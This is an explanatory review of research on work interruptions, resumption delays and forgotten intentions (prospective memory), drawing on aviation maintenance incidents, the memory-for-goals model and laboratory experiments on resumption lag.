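# Interruptions, Resuming Tasks and Forgotten Intentions in Operational Work

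## What an interruption leaves to be remembered

An interruption is a break in one task, caused by the arrival of another, after which the worker intends to return to the first. It takes time and attention while it lasts, but much of the harm comes later, when the worker has to remember that the first task is unfinished and where it stopped. Psychologists, accident investigators and specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment and procedures) have studied this problem in cockpits, control towers, hangars, hospitals and offices. People who supervise several AI agents and return to each from time to time now face a version of it.

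In *An Overview of Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance*, a review for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), Hobbs (2008) quotes a technician's incident report. The technician noticed that an aircraft's nose strut, the leg that carries the nose wheel, looked lower than normal, put a locking pin in the nose gear as an added precaution, and serviced the strut. While the technician was putting the equipment away, a catering employee asked for ground power on another aircraft at another gate. The pin was still in place when the first aircraft departed, and the crew found that they could not retract the nose gear and had to return to the gate.

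The story fits the general timeline of interruptions in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003). The caterer's request is the alert. The interruption lag is the time between the alert and the start of work at the other gate, when the technician could have pulled the pin, or at least thought about it before leaving. Connecting the ground power is the interrupting task. The resumption lag begins when that task is finished and ends with the first action back on the original job, but the technician never returned to the pin.

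The strut job is the primary task here only because the technician suspended it. Trafton and colleagues do not use "primary" to mean more important or urgent, and the aircraft waiting for power may well have deserved priority. The interruption lag also varies a good deal. It is zero when a computer screen changes without warning, but when a colleague is standing in the doorway, the worker can often finish a line or a calculation first, and office workers strongly tend to do so.

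### Late, at the wrong step, or never

Slow resumption is the easiest failure to measure. Trafton and colleagues measured the resumption lag, the time from the return of the primary task's screen to the participant's first mouse click or key press. Because people pause between actions even when they aren't interrupted, the researchers also subtracted each person's average gap between actions and treated the remainder as the delay caused by the interruption. Other researchers use time on task, the total time a person spends on the primary task, excluding the interruption. In their review *Failures Due to Interruptions or Distractions*, Couffe and Michael (2017) recommend the resumption lag for studying how people resume a task, and time on task for studying effects that appear later.

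*Remembrance of Things Future* (Dismukes, 2010) describes a pharmacy technician's error that neither clock would have caught. The technician was preparing an intravenous bag and was about to reach for the last ingredient, sodium chloride, when a colleague called for help. When he returned to the bag a few minutes later, he left the sodium chloride out. The patient who received it developed a severe sodium deficiency and had to stay longer in hospital. The technician may have resumed the work promptly but at the wrong step.

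Researchers can detect this kind of failure only by checking whether the person left out, repeated or misordered any steps after returning to the task. One skipped step hardly changes an overall accuracy score, and Couffe and Michael judge that accuracy has proved less sensitive to interruptions than the timing measures.

In *Task Interruptions*, a review chapter, Trafton and Monk suggest that people sometimes mistake a step they were about to do for one they have done, which could explain why they skip it without noticing. According to Dismukes, someone who has done a routine procedure hundreds of times may also confuse today's unfinished round with an earlier finished one, or remember starting the sequence and assume they did the rest. *Go Back Three Steps* (2019), an article in the New Zealand aviation safety magazine *Vector*, passes on a similar warning that people returning to a task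 tend to believe they are further along than they are. This advice comes from safety practice and isn't backed by measurements, but the pharmacy case fits it well.

A task that nobody resumes has no resumption lag, so the mean lag leaves out forgotten tasks. If an operator returns to nine tasks out of ten, in three seconds each time, and forgets the tenth, the mean is three seconds. It would still be three seconds if the operator had forgotten five. The right measure is the proportion of suspended tasks that people resume, and *Prospective Memory, Concurrent Task Management, and Pilot Error*, by Dismukes and Nowinski, reports an experiment that used this measure. Dismukes points out that most laboratory studies of interruption involve just two tasks, with the suspended one plainly waiting, so they measure delay rather than forgetting. In the study by Trafton and colleagues, the software returned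 participants to the primary task, so they could not forget to go back to it.

The distinction between wrong and missing resumption depends partly on how finely one divides the work. The technician at the gate resumed at the wrong step if he or she went back to collect the equipment and walked away from the pin, but never resumed the job at all without going back. The report that Hobbs quotes leaves open which happened. Either way, the result is an omission error, meaning a required step was left out, and Hobbs cautions that recording an omission alone gives little insight into its cause. The person may have forgotten the step, but may also have thought that the procedure did not call for it or assumed that a colleague would do it, and those are not failures of memory.

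### Remembering without a prompt

The technician who left the pin in place had a deferred intention, an action that someone means to do or finish later because they can't now. Remembering such an action at the right moment is called prospective memory. Dismukes and Nowinski define it by three features: an intention to act later, when circumstances permit; a delay before the chance comes (the retention interval), filled with other, mostly unrelated activity; and the lack of an explicit prompt when the moment arrives.

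That last feature separates prospective memory from memory for content, which psychologists call retrospective memory. In most tests of memory for content, an examiner asks for a date or a list of words, and the person searches for it. Nobody asks for a deferred intention, so the person has to begin the search on their own, usually in the middle of something else.

This is also why people who have forgotten to do something can usually say what they meant to do as soon as someone asks. The intention was simple and still in memory, but nothing had prompted them to retrieve it until they heard the question.

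Dismukes and Nowinski illustrate the point with a 1991 collision at Los Angeles. A tower controller had told a commuter aircraft to wait on the runway while she dealt with aircraft crossing the other end. She forgot to clear it for take-off and cleared another aircraft to land on the same runway, and 34 people died. They write that if somebody had asked her a minute earlier what she planned for the waiting aircraft, she would almost certainly have been able to describe the sequence she intended. Nobody can verify that in her case, but researchers do question participants in laboratory experiments. In a common type of experiment, participants rate a series of words and must also press a special key whenever a particular word appears. Many fail to press it on some or even most occasions, but Dismukes reports that when questioned afterwards they have little difficulty naming both the key and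 the word.

People sometimes forget the content as well. They walk into a room and cannot think what they came for, or cannot tell whether they have already taken today's tablet. An interrupted task can require both kinds of memory, because the worker has to remember to go back, which is prospective, and has to know where things stood, which is largely a matter of content. The pharmacy technician remembered to go back but still left out an ingredient.

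Probably not everyone who leaves a task forms a clear intention to return. The aircraft technician may never have thought "I must take that pin out when I get back". Dismukes and Nowinski argue that the original plan to do the job properly still contained that intention, which they call implicit. They point out that people in this position say, if asked, that they mean to finish, and those who forget say that they had meant to. They also suspect that implicit intentions are easier to forget, because the person has not linked the return to a cue, which is something he or she is likely to see, hear or think of later that could bring the intention back.

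Lia Kvavilashvili and Judi Ellis proposed in 1996 to keep the term "prospective memory" for delayed tasks that a person has explicitly and individually resolved to do, which would apparently exclude interrupted tasks that nobody resumes. Dismukes accepts that the distinction helps to explain why people forget, but prefers the wider use of the term because the people concerned think of themselves as having forgotten. The wider use is probably the only practical one for operational work, since an investigator can establish that a pin stayed in but can hardly establish whether the technician had a particular thought on the way to the next gate. It does require some caution about laboratory results, because participants instructed to press a key have an explicit intention by design, and what helps them may not help somebody whose intention was never explicit.

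### Interruptions, switching by choice and interleaved tasks

Only some disturbances leave something to remember. In Couffe and Michael's definition of an interruption, an expected or unexpected event introduces a new task, and the person suspends the primary task for a time, intending to return and complete it. A bang at the far end of the hangar is normally only a distraction, because it draws attention for a moment but the person does not take up a second task. Couffe and Michael concede that the line between the two is hard to draw, because a person has to take in a distraction to some extent before deciding whether to respond.

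People also interrupt themselves. Adler and Benbunan-Fich (2013) use the term self-interruption for when a person's own thoughts or choices lead them to stop one task and attend to another. An external interruption starts with something in the surroundings, such as an alert or a notification. In workplace observational studies cited by Couffe and Michael, around 40% of interruptions were self-interruptions. Someone who switches by choice can pick a sensible stopping point, but they still have to remember the suspended task, just as they would after an external interruption. If they forget it, an investigator will find no phone call or visitor to explain why.

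In interleaving, by contrast, several tasks continue side by side and the person keeps moving among them. Dismukes describes pilots whose fuel has become unevenly distributed between the tanks. They run both engines from the fuller tank for some minutes while doing other work, and must keep glancing at the gauges to know when to switch back. There is no interrupting task whose end marks the moment to return. Pilots report becoming absorbed in the other work and not checking the fuel often enough.

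In other combinations, either task can be neglected for the other, so it makes little sense to call one primary. A single resumption lag also describes these cases poorly. It is more useful to know how long each task went unchecked and how long it could safely have been left.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Experimenters decide when the interruption comes and know exactly what the participant was supposed to do next, so they can change one condition at a time and attribute any difference in the results to it. The drawback of this control is that the delays are short, the tasks are neatly defined, and the instructions are more explicit than most workers get.

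Accident investigators start instead with a real omission and the circumstances around it. ATSB's *Foreign object debris involving Airbus A380, VH-OQK* (2026) describes how maintainers in Sydney left a work light inside the wing of a Qantas airliner on 7 January 2026. The aircraft flew to Dallas and back before anyone found the light. The engineer who certified the aircraft had 37 years' experience with the airline. Shortly before signing, the engineer went to the office to deal with an unexpected change of engine maintenance policy, then came back and released the aircraft without running the report of unreturned tools, a check the engineer knew well.

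In its summary, the ATSB points to the lack of any prompt in the maintenance software rather than to the trip to the office. The crew had also had a morning of unplanned aircraft tows, a failed power unit, heat and an early departure to meet. One case cannot show which of these mattered, and investigators rarely get to examine the days when the same engineer went to the office, came back and ran the check.

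Airline procedures are written down in such detail that an observer in the cockpit can readily spot a departure from them, whether or not it has consequences. Pilots' own incident reports cover far more flights than any observer could, but Dismukes and Nowinski warn against treating them as a count of errors. In the American system, pilots who report gain some immunity from prosecution, so they have most reason to report mistakes that could get them into trouble.

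Trafton and Monk cite a field study in which researchers followed office workers through the working day and found that they resumed about 77% of interrupted tasks on the same day. The other 23% may include tasks that people left for the next morning or sensibly dropped, as well as those they forgot, so it is not a rate of forgetting. Observers cannot tell these cases apart without asking the workers why they did not resume a task.

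## How memory theory explains lost and recovered goals

The most common explanation of resumption failures treats an unfinished task as an ordinary memory, which fades while the person is busy with something else and comes back if they are reminded of it. In *Memory for goals*, Altmann and Trafton (2002) turned this idea into a mathematical model. They define a goal as a mental representation of an intention, which can be as large as servicing a strut or as small as pulling out a pin.

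### Why they rejected the goal stack

Earlier theories gave goals their own special memory. Many computer models of problem solving kept goals in a stack, where each new goal goes on top of the last. Once the person achieves the top goal, the one underneath becomes current again. A stack suits problems in which one step has to wait for a smaller one, but it rules out forgetting, because a suspended goal stays in place however long the other work takes. A technician with such a memory would have connected the ground power and gone straight back to the pin.

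Altmann and Trafton argue that the goal stack began as a convenience. Early researchers assumed that old goals were available when needed so that they could simulate the order in which people tackle the parts of a problem without also building a theory of memory. Later psychologists treated this assumption as a fact about the mind. The evidence is against it. When a task doesn't force people to take the newest goal first, they choose goals in various orders, and they regularly forget certain kinds of step. John Anderson and Christian Lebiere, whose own model had a stack, admitted they were not "particularly sanguine" about its perfect memory.

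Some experiments seem to show that intentions have a special status in memory. People remember the script of an action better when they are about to perform it than when they are about to watch someone else perform it. Altmann and Trafton point out that rehearsal may explain this advantage. In one well-known experiment, participants had two seconds between learning which action they would perform and taking the memory test, which was long enough to rehearse a short phrase at least once. Altmann and Trafton had not tested this explanation, but if it is right, the advantage should shrink when participants have no time to rehearse.

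### Interference, strengthening and priming

Altmann and Trafton replaced the stack with the ordinary memory mechanisms of ACT-R, a general computer model of cognition that Anderson and colleagues developed. Every item in memory has a level of activation, and a person who searches memory retrieves whichever item is most active at that instant. Old goals fade gradually, so many of them are still in memory at any moment. The interference level is the expected activation of the most active wrong goal. A goal above that level is more likely to come to mind than any other, but a wrong goal can still come to mind instead because activation also fluctuates at random.

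A new goal has to rise above the clutter of old goals in memory before the person can act on it. The person strengthens it by concentrating on it, which in the model means retrieving it repeatedly, up to ten times a second. Under the strengthening constraint, this must last long enough that the person doesn't lose the goal before acting on it, but not so long that the goal lingers after it is finished and interferes with later ones. Altmann and Trafton calculated that if a new goal arises every seven seconds, one to two seconds of strengthening is about right. By their formula, spending three seconds on every goal instead of one and a half roughly halves each new goal's lead over the old ones.

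A suspended goal must compete with goals the person has strengthened since, so it needs priming, the extra activation an item receives when the person attends to a cue linked with it. According to the priming constraint, the person must have had the cue and the goal in mind together before suspending the task, and must meet the cue again when it is time to resume. If the technician looked at the strut while thinking about the pin, the strut could later act as a cue, but not while the technician was at another gate and couldn't see it. A cue can also be a thought, or the previous step in a familiar routine.

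Removing the pin was also easy to forget because it came after the main purpose of the job had been achieved. People tend to forget such steps, as when a driver fills the tank and leaves the filler cap on the pump. The aim of getting fuel primes the step of replacing the cap, but only until the tank is full. On this model forgetting is the default, so Altmann and Trafton infer that people who usually remember have learned to use the preceding step as a cue. An interruption between the two steps can separate the cue from the action.

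### Testing the model on a puzzle

Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Suppose four disks are on peg A and the largest, disk 4, has to reach peg C. Disk 3 must first go to B, so disk 2 must go to C, so disk 1 must go to B. The solver can make only the last of these moves immediately and has to suspend the other three goals. By the time disks 1 and 2 have moved, the solver has spent five to ten seconds thinking about other things since deciding where disk 3 should go. In the simulation, the disk itself is the cue for recalling its goal, because the solver looked at it while planning and sees it again when a move uncovers it.

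In data from an earlier experiment by Anderson and colleagues, the simulation accounted for 99% of the variation in the time between moves on four-disk puzzles and 95% on five-disk puzzles. When Altmann and Trafton disabled the simulation's memory for goals, so that it had to plan afresh, the five-disk figure fell to 52%. But a model with a goal stack fitted the times equally well, so the close fit is not a reason to prefer either theory.

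The better evidence comes from errors, which the stack model never makes. Altmann and Trafton used the settings they had chosen to fit the times to predict how many moves people would need. For four disks the minimum is 15 moves; the simulation averaged 17.7 and people averaged 19.2. For five disks the minimum is 31, and the averages were 50.6 and 53.5. The predicted totals are within 10% of the observed ones, but the match is less exact for unnecessary moves. With four disks, the simulation averaged 2.7 of these and people averaged 4.2. There was also no direct evidence that people used the disks as cues. The results support the account of how people forget and retrieve goals, but they do not test what happens when someone else interrupts the work, because nobody interrupted the solvers.

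### The equation and a worked example

In the model, past use contributes this much to a goal's activation:

activation = ln(n / √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal, T is the number of seconds since they formed it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each retrieval raises the goal's activation. Between retrievals, activation falls by about 0.35 each time the goal's age doubles, so it falls as much between 10 and 20 seconds as between 20 and 40.

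Suppose a worker retrieves a goal 10 times in 4 seconds and then takes a phone call. When the call starts, the goal's activation is ln(10/2), or 1.61. During the 60-second call, the worker doesn't think of the old goal but retrieves the goal of the call 20 times.

| Goal | Retrievals (n) | Age in seconds (T) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old goal when the call begins | 10 | 4 | 1.61 |
| Old goal when the call ends | 10 | 64 | 0.22 |
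| Goal of the call when it ends | 20 | 60 | 0.95 |
| Old goal when the call ends, if the worker prepared for 2 seconds | 20 | 66 | 0.90 |

When the call ends, its goal is ahead of the old one by 0.73, so without a cue the worker will probably keep thinking about the call. In the last row, the worker pauses for 2 seconds before answering and retrieves the old goal 10 more times. After that call, the call's goal is ahead by only 0.05, and a small cue, such as a glimpse of the open document, is enough to bring the old task back.

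These inputs are illustrative, because nobody can count how often a worker retrieves a goal. The gaps also determine only how likely each goal is to come to mind first. With the amount of random fluctuation that Altmann and Trafton used in their simulation, the old goal would come to mind first about one time in six without preparation and almost half the time with it, even with no cue.

The simple equation is a shortcut for a longer one in ACT-R:

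activation = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d) + β

Each t is the time since one retrieval, d is the rate of decay (usually 0.5), and β is a starting value, which Altmann and Trafton set to zero. A recent retrieval adds more to the sum than an old one. If the retrievals are evenly spaced over the goal's lifetime, the sum is about 2n/√T. Dropping the 2 lowers every item's activation equally and gives the simple version.

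### How an intention can return unprompted

A person solving the Tower of Hanoi has to choose a next move, which gives them a reason to search memory. Jessica Nowinski and Key Dismukes developed their associative activation model for deferred intentions in general, which people usually have to remember without such a prompt.

As Dismukes and Nowinski describe it, the model also borrows from ACT-R. After forming an intention, people usually turn to other work and leave the intention in long-term memory. There it keeps some baseline activation, which depends on how often and how recently they have retrieved it. Whatever they are attending to sends further activation to linked items in memory. If the intention's total activation passes a threshold and exceeds that of competing memories, they suddenly remember it.

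A cue has a limited amount of activation, which is divided among everything linked to it. Cues with few other associations should therefore work better, and Mark McDaniel and Gilles Einstein found that unfamiliar words such as "bole" and "monad" were more effective than common ones. Indirect links are also weaker. Participants remembered to press a key more often when told to respond to the word "apple" than when told to respond to any fruit's name, which requires an extra step from the word to its category.

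This helps to explain why "when I've finished this" is a poor reminder. The end of an interruption is a state of affairs rather than an object or a sound, so the person has to recognise it from various signs, which may have no link to the old task. Meanwhile, the next job draws attention to its own materials, which prime its own goals. People may also remember an intention when they can't act on it. Dismukes and Nowinski give the example of someone who means to ask a colleague for a paper and remembers while reading a related one, when the colleague isn't there.

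The same account covers implicit intentions. A pilot who always sets the wing flaps after the engine-start checklist doesn't need to form a new intention on each flight, because finishing the checklist is the cue. If there is slush on the taxiway and the crew must set the flaps later, the usual cue comes too early to help. They are then likely to forget the flaps unless they choose a new point at which to set them and something to remind them.

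### Watching for the moment, or being reminded

Psychologists disagree about whether meeting a cue is enough to bring back an intention. According to the preparatory attention and memory model, which Cohen and Jaudas (2012) describe, a person can retrieve a delayed intention only while giving some attention to watching for the right moment. This monitoring draws on the same limited attention as the current task. Holding an intention should therefore always slow other work to some degree, and people should forget more often when that work is hard. Many experiments have found that participants respond more slowly while they have an intention to remember.

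The opposing view is that retrieval is spontaneous. Cohen (2008), in *Number of cues influences the cost of remembering to remember*, explains that the cue brings the intention back without effort, provided the person takes in the cue fully and has linked it well enough to the action beforehand. On this view, holding an intention need not impair other work, and Richard Marsh and colleagues found no significant impairment in some experiments.

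Slower work suggests that participants were monitoring, but it doesn't prove that they would have forgotten without monitoring. An experiment that finds no slowing may have been too insensitive to detect it. McDaniel, Umanath and colleagues (2015) add in *Dual pathways to prospective remembering* that the experimental setting inclines participants to monitor, which can hide spontaneous retrieval.

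McDaniel and Einstein's compromise, the multiprocess framework, is that people use both automatic retrieval and monitoring, depending on the task. *Improving children's ability to remember intentions*, a 2023 review, describes when they use each. Retrieval tends to be automatic when the cue is conspicuous, when it is strongly linked to the intention, or when the current work already requires the person to examine it. People rely on monitoring when the cue is easy to miss, when they have to act at a certain time, or when the intention is important. For example, a pilot may have to report passing 10,000 feet. If the pilot is already following the altimeter, the framework implies that remembering to report will disrupt other work little or not at all. If the pilot is busy reprogramming a computer, remembering should require regular altitude checks, which should slow the programming.

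Spontaneous retrieval also needs some attention. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* describes two experiments in which Harrison and colleagues encouraged participants to rely on it. A moderately demanding second task did no detectable harm, but a very demanding one, generating random numbers, disrupted spontaneous retrieval. Dismukes and Nowinski argue that heavy work can cause such effects by keeping people from noticing a cue or taking it in properly. Forgetting under a heavy workload therefore does not by itself prove that people had been monitoring for a cue.

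The details of monitoring are also not fully settled. *Is Prospective Memory Monitoring Governed by Dual Processes* (Valdez and Bugg, 2026) describes monitoring as selective, with people watching more closely where they expect the cue and less closely elsewhere. An influential 2003 model divides monitoring into a general readiness to retrieve the intention and active checks for the cue, but Valdez and Bugg note that nobody had replicated the findings behind it.

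The multiprocess framework seems the most plausible of these positions for work outside the laboratory. Dismukes and Nowinski doubt that people can both monitor for long and do a real job adequately, especially since they hold many different intentions at once. If they are right, a person who leaves a task for more than a short while depends mostly on what they happen to notice.

### Other accounts of finding one's place

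Once people have remembered to return to a task, they still have to work out where they were. In *A Process-Model Account of Task Interruption and Resumption*, Salvucci, Monk and Trafton apply the memory-for-goals model to the problem state, the short-lived information that a task carries from one step to the next, such as the two numbers in a half-finished sum. In the related theory of threaded cognition, only one task at a time can use the resource that holds this information, so an interrupting task that needs its own problem state displaces the primary task's. Borst, Taatgen and van Rijn based *What Makes Interruptions Disruptive* (2015) on this bottleneck. An interruption that requires people to keep intermediate results in mind should therefore be more disruptive than an equally long one that does not.

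To investigate when people rehearse the problem state, Salvucci and colleagues simulated five strategies and compared the results with people's resumption lags after interruptions of 3, 8 and 13 seconds. Real participants' lags depended on the length of the interruption, but this effect disappeared in the simulation with rehearsal throughout the interruption. With three rehearsals just before the interruption, as in Altmann and Trafton's original version, the effect was too large. Strategies with roughly 6 to 13 rehearsals fitted the data well, including one with all the rehearsal before the interruption. The researchers favour rehearsal in the first few seconds of the interruption, because that would also explain why participants seemed to do the interrupting task a little worse when it was very short. But this dip was statistically significant in only one of three experiments, so the timing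 remains uncertain.

A later addition to the memory-for-goals model deals with resuming at the wrong step. *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, a 2025 article, explains that people keep their place by combining memory of the steps just completed with general knowledge of the sequence. The memory of the latest step is normally the most active, but all these memories fade. Someone who mistakes an earlier step for the latest one will repeat work.

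In *On Reconstruction of Task Context after Interruption* (2010), Salvucci argues that in many kinds of work people resume by looking at the task again and taking in the information they need, so they may often not have to remember their place. A driver who looks back at the road, for example, has little need to remember where the other cars were. Trafton and colleagues had left this kind of reconstruction out of their analysis on the grounds that people seem to retrieve goals from memory even when they could work them out from the display.

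Labonté and Vachon (2021), in *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, found signs of both processes. Their 110 participants followed five target dots among twelve moving ones, and the dots kept moving out of sight while the participants checked sums for 5, 15 or 30 seconds. People with greater working memory capacity, the ability to keep information in mind despite interference, identified more targets after every length of interruption. Those who did well on a visual search test resumed faster after 15 and 30 seconds. Together, the two abilities explained only 7 to 8% of the differences in speed after those two lengths of interruption, and correlations can't show how participants actually resumed the task. Still, it makes sense that searching matters more as the remembered scene goes out of date.

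Memory can also guide where people look. Altmann and Trafton's *Memory for goals* does not explain how people find the right place on a screen, as Ratwani (2008) points out. In *Goal and Spatial Memory Following Interruption*, Brudzinski, Ratwani and Trafton had 19 students copy the odd numbers from a column and interrupted them for 15 seconds at a time. In over 60% of cases, the students first looked back within two cells of where they had stopped. They took 3.76 seconds on average to resume. A simulation that started again from the top took 6.07 seconds, one with perfect memory for the location took 2.97, and one that stored only whether the location was in the top, middle or bottom of the column took 3.70. People apparently remember roughly where they were and search from there.

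Skill may also help. Oulasvirta (2006) notes that experienced programmers can quickly return to large mental representations of code, which is hard to explain if resuming a task depends entirely on a few quickly fading items in memory.

People may instead suppress the old task when they leave it, and return to it slowly because they have to overcome the suppression. In experiments on rapid switching between simple tasks, people are slower to return to a task they have only just left, and Altmann and Trafton concede that their model doesn't explain this. In *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts*, Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2023) looked for suppression after interruptions. Participants made a fixed series of judgments about digits, such as whether a digit was odd or even. In all three experiments, they did better after an interruption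 if the next judgment was the same kind as the last one before the interruption. This suggests that the old step had stayed active. Hirsch and colleagues caution that their design may have been poorly suited to detecting suppression, and that people might still suppress a task as a whole.

### What the theories predict, and over what time scale

The memory-for-goals model implies that people should take longer to resume a task after longer interruptions, with the delay growing fastest over the first seconds of the interruption. Demanding interruptions should delay people more than easy ones of the same length, because they leave less opportunity to rehearse the suspended goal. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) found both effects in interruptions of up to a minute.

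A second or two of preparation should be enough to help. Cues should help too, but only if they are available both before the interruption, when the person links them to the goal, and afterwards. In *Task Interruption*, Altmann and Trafton (2004) later tested the role of cues in the resumption lag. Eye movements recorded by Andrews (2009) suggest that a single look may be enough to form a link.

According to Dismukes and Nowinski's model, people should remember to resume an interrupted task more often if they have time to form an explicit intention to do so when the interruption starts, and if something makes them notice that the interruption is over before the next job takes their attention.

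The numbers are less reliable than the directions of the effects. Trafton and colleagues note that the simple equation seems to match behaviour reasonably well for up to a few tens of seconds, and that the fuller one may do better over longer periods. The worked example runs past that limit, at just over a minute, and breaks the assumption that retrievals are evenly spaced, because all the retrievals of the old goal came before the call. On the same scale, the fuller equation puts the old goal at about −0.45 without preparation and 0.24 with it, compared with 0.88 for the goal of the call. Preparing still adds about 0.7, but it leaves the old goal 0.64 below the goal of the call instead of 0.05, so the cue would have to be much stronger.

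## Experiments on how long it takes to resume a task

### A warning before the interruption

Trafton and colleagues tested whether people use a few seconds' notice to prepare for an interruption, and whether it helps them to resume. Seventeen employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory played a planning game in which they equipped simulated tanks with fuel and munitions and sent them to attack three destinations. Over three 20-minute sessions, the computer interrupted each person 30 times with a second game, in which they spent about 30 seconds classifying objects on a radar-like display as hostile or neutral. Eight participants saw a pair of eyes flash in the corner of the screen and then had 8 seconds, with mouse and keyboard frozen, before the second game began. The other nine had no warning.

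The researchers did not tell participants to prepare, but all participants talked aloud as they worked, so the researchers could hear when they did. Those with a warning prepared on an average of 13.5 of the 30 occasions, nearly always during the 8 seconds, compared with 3.1 for those without one. About 62% of the preparatory remarks were about what to do next, such as reducing a tank's load of munitions on returning, and the rest were about what the person had just been doing. Most of the remarks (79%) referred to something visible on the screen. Participants may also have prepared silently, so the counts are a better guide to the difference between the groups than to how often people prepare.

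In the first session, participants who had a warning resumed the tank game faster. The others then improved with practice, and in the second and third sessions the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant, although with groups this small the experiment could easily have missed a modest lasting benefit. Even in the first session, the warning froze the screen for 8 seconds and saved only about 4 seconds afterwards. Based on their model, Trafton and colleagues suggest that a warning of one or two seconds would work equally well.

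*Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2006) tested a 2-second pause before an interruption. Participants solved the Tower of London, a puzzle in which they moved five coloured disks between three pegs to match a picture. After the third of six planned moves, a list of moods appeared and they had to pick the one that fitted best. The next move took 3.50 seconds on average without an interruption and 6.65 seconds when the list immediately covered the whole screen. When the puzzle froze for 2 seconds before the list appeared, the move took 4.81 seconds, so the pause took about as much time as it saved.

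A pause of this kind moves the work of resuming from after the interruption to before it. That can still be worthwhile if the seconds after the return matter more, as they would for a driver looking back at the road. The same experiment also tested showing the list in a small window in the corner, with the puzzle still in view. This required no enforced wait, and the next move took 4.91 seconds. Because the 2-second pause worked just as well as keeping the puzzle visible throughout, Hodgetts and Jones concluded that seeing the task at the moment of leaving it is what matters.

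### Longer and harder interruptions

For a long time it was unclear whether the length of an interruption mattered. In 1989, Gillie and Broadbent interrupted a computer game with simple arithmetic, for 30 seconds in one experiment and 2.75 minutes in another, and found no harm from either. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, offer two explanations. Gillie and Broadbent compared performance before and after the interruption as a whole, which can hide a brief delay when people return to the task. A suspended goal may also fade mostly in the first seconds, in which case extending an interruption beyond 30 seconds would make little difference.

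Monk and colleagues therefore used shorter interruptions and timed the first click after each one. Students programmed a simulated video recorder for a few seconds at a time, and in between the computer made them follow a moving aircraft symbol with the mouse. In the first experiment, with 12 students and interruptions of 3, 8 and 13 seconds, the resumption lag averaged 1.55 seconds, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks in uninterrupted work, and it rose with the length of the interruption. A second experiment, which yielded usable data from 11 students, extended the range to 58 seconds. The lag grew quickly at first and began to level off somewhere between 13 and 23 seconds. This curve fitted the averages:

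resumption lag in milliseconds = 1,032 + 189.4 × ln(length of interruption in seconds)

The fitted curve gives a resumption time of about 1.2 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.5 seconds after 13 seconds and 1.8 seconds after 58. It accounts for 98.9% of the variation, but only among six averages.

Hodgetts and Jones's *Interruption of the Tower of London Task* reports another set of experiments in which people also took longer to resume after longer interruptions. The 20 students took about 4.9 seconds to make their next move after a 6-second interruption and 6.1 seconds after an 18-second one, compared with 2.65 seconds without an interruption. For half the interruptions, the button that opened the interrupting task showed how long it would last. Students could look at the puzzle for as long as they liked before pressing the button, but they did not prepare any longer for the long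 interruptions.

Both groups of researchers then kept the length of the interruption the same and varied what people had to do during it. Monk and colleagues divided 36 students into three groups. One group looked at a blank screen, another followed the aircraft symbol, and the third heard a series of letters and judged whether each came earlier or later in the alphabet than the one before. Hodgetts and Jones interrupted 27 students for 9 seconds at a time with a blank screen, four easy sums or one hard sum such as 27 + 38.

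| Average time to the next action, in seconds | No interruption | Blank screen | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk and colleagues | not measured | 1.32 | 1.61 | 1.79 |
| Hodgetts and Jones | 1.99 | 2.84 | 5.17 | 6.80 |

The order is the same in both experiments, but the differences are much larger in the second. One likely reason is that Hodgetts and Jones hid the picture of the finished puzzle, so students had to remember their planned moves. The students with the video recorder had a card beside the screen with the programme details, and the computer put the cursor back where they had left it.

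The length of an interruption also had a greater effect on the resumption lag when the interruption was hard. In the experiment by Monk and colleagues, each extra second added about 39 milliseconds to the lag when students were comparing letters, but only about 11 when the screen was blank. Less opportunity to rehearse during hard interruptions would explain this. With the aircraft symbol, the effect of length was clear in the first two experiments but not statistically significant in the third.

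Hodgetts and Jones doubt that rehearsal is the whole explanation. Their students were free to rehearse during the blank screen, yet still took almost a second longer than usual to make the next move. Hodgetts and Jones suggest that a hard task may instead use up a limited supply of activation that would otherwise help keep the old goal available. Neither experiment recorded whether people were rehearsing, so neither can settle the question.

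One hard sum delayed people more than four easy ones, so the delay does not depend simply on how many new goals the interruption brings. When another 24 students did the sums between two puzzles instead of in the middle of one, the difficulty of the sums did not reliably affect how long they took to start the next puzzle. The harder sum therefore caused trouble when people had an unfinished plan to keep in mind, and not just because it was harder to stop thinking about. This is a good reason to finish a small unit of work, where possible, before attending to an interruption.

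### What people see as they leave and as they return

The memory-for-goals model implies that cues have to be available when a person returns to a task. Hodgetts and Jones tested this by rearranging the colours of the disks while the mood list covered the screen. They changed the picture of the finished puzzle in the same way, so the same moves still solved it. The next move took 5.69 seconds with the new colours and 4.83 seconds with the old ones.

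In a follow-up experiment with 26 students, rearranging the disk colours, which matter for solving the puzzle, again slowed people down (6.62 seconds, against 5.72 with no change). Turning the pegs from black to grey, which doesn't matter for solving it, had no effect (5.68 seconds). This suggests that the earlier delay wasn't just the distraction of an unexpected change.

The most informative experiment combined the changed colours with a pause before the interruption. Forty students sometimes had 3 seconds to look at the frozen puzzle and sometimes had none. The pause helped them resume faster, but only if the colours were still the same when they returned. New colours should not have cancelled this benefit if the students had spent the pause repeating "I'm halfway through" to themselves. It seems more likely that they were linking the next move to a particular disk. Hodgetts and Jones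 acknowledge that people may instead check on their return whether the old plan still applies, and that this check may take longer when the display looks different.

Altmann and Trafton had used the tank game to test whether people also need to see the cues before leaving. They ran four experiments with 24 students each, giving warnings of 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds. The game stayed visible during the warning for half the students, and the screen went blank for the other half. Overall, the students took 3.8 seconds to make their first move after an interruption, twice the usual 1.9 seconds between actions. Seeing the game during the warning made a statistically reliable difference only when the warning lasted 8 seconds.

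Even that result is hard to interpret. People who could see the game did not resume faster after longer warnings, as would be expected if they needed several seconds to find and memorise cues. Those with the blank screen resumed more slowly after longer warnings, and Altmann and Trafton suggest that these participants may have become bored and let their minds wander. They also point out that the trend could be due to chance, since a combined analysis found no reliable evidence that the effect of seeing the game depended on the length of the warning.

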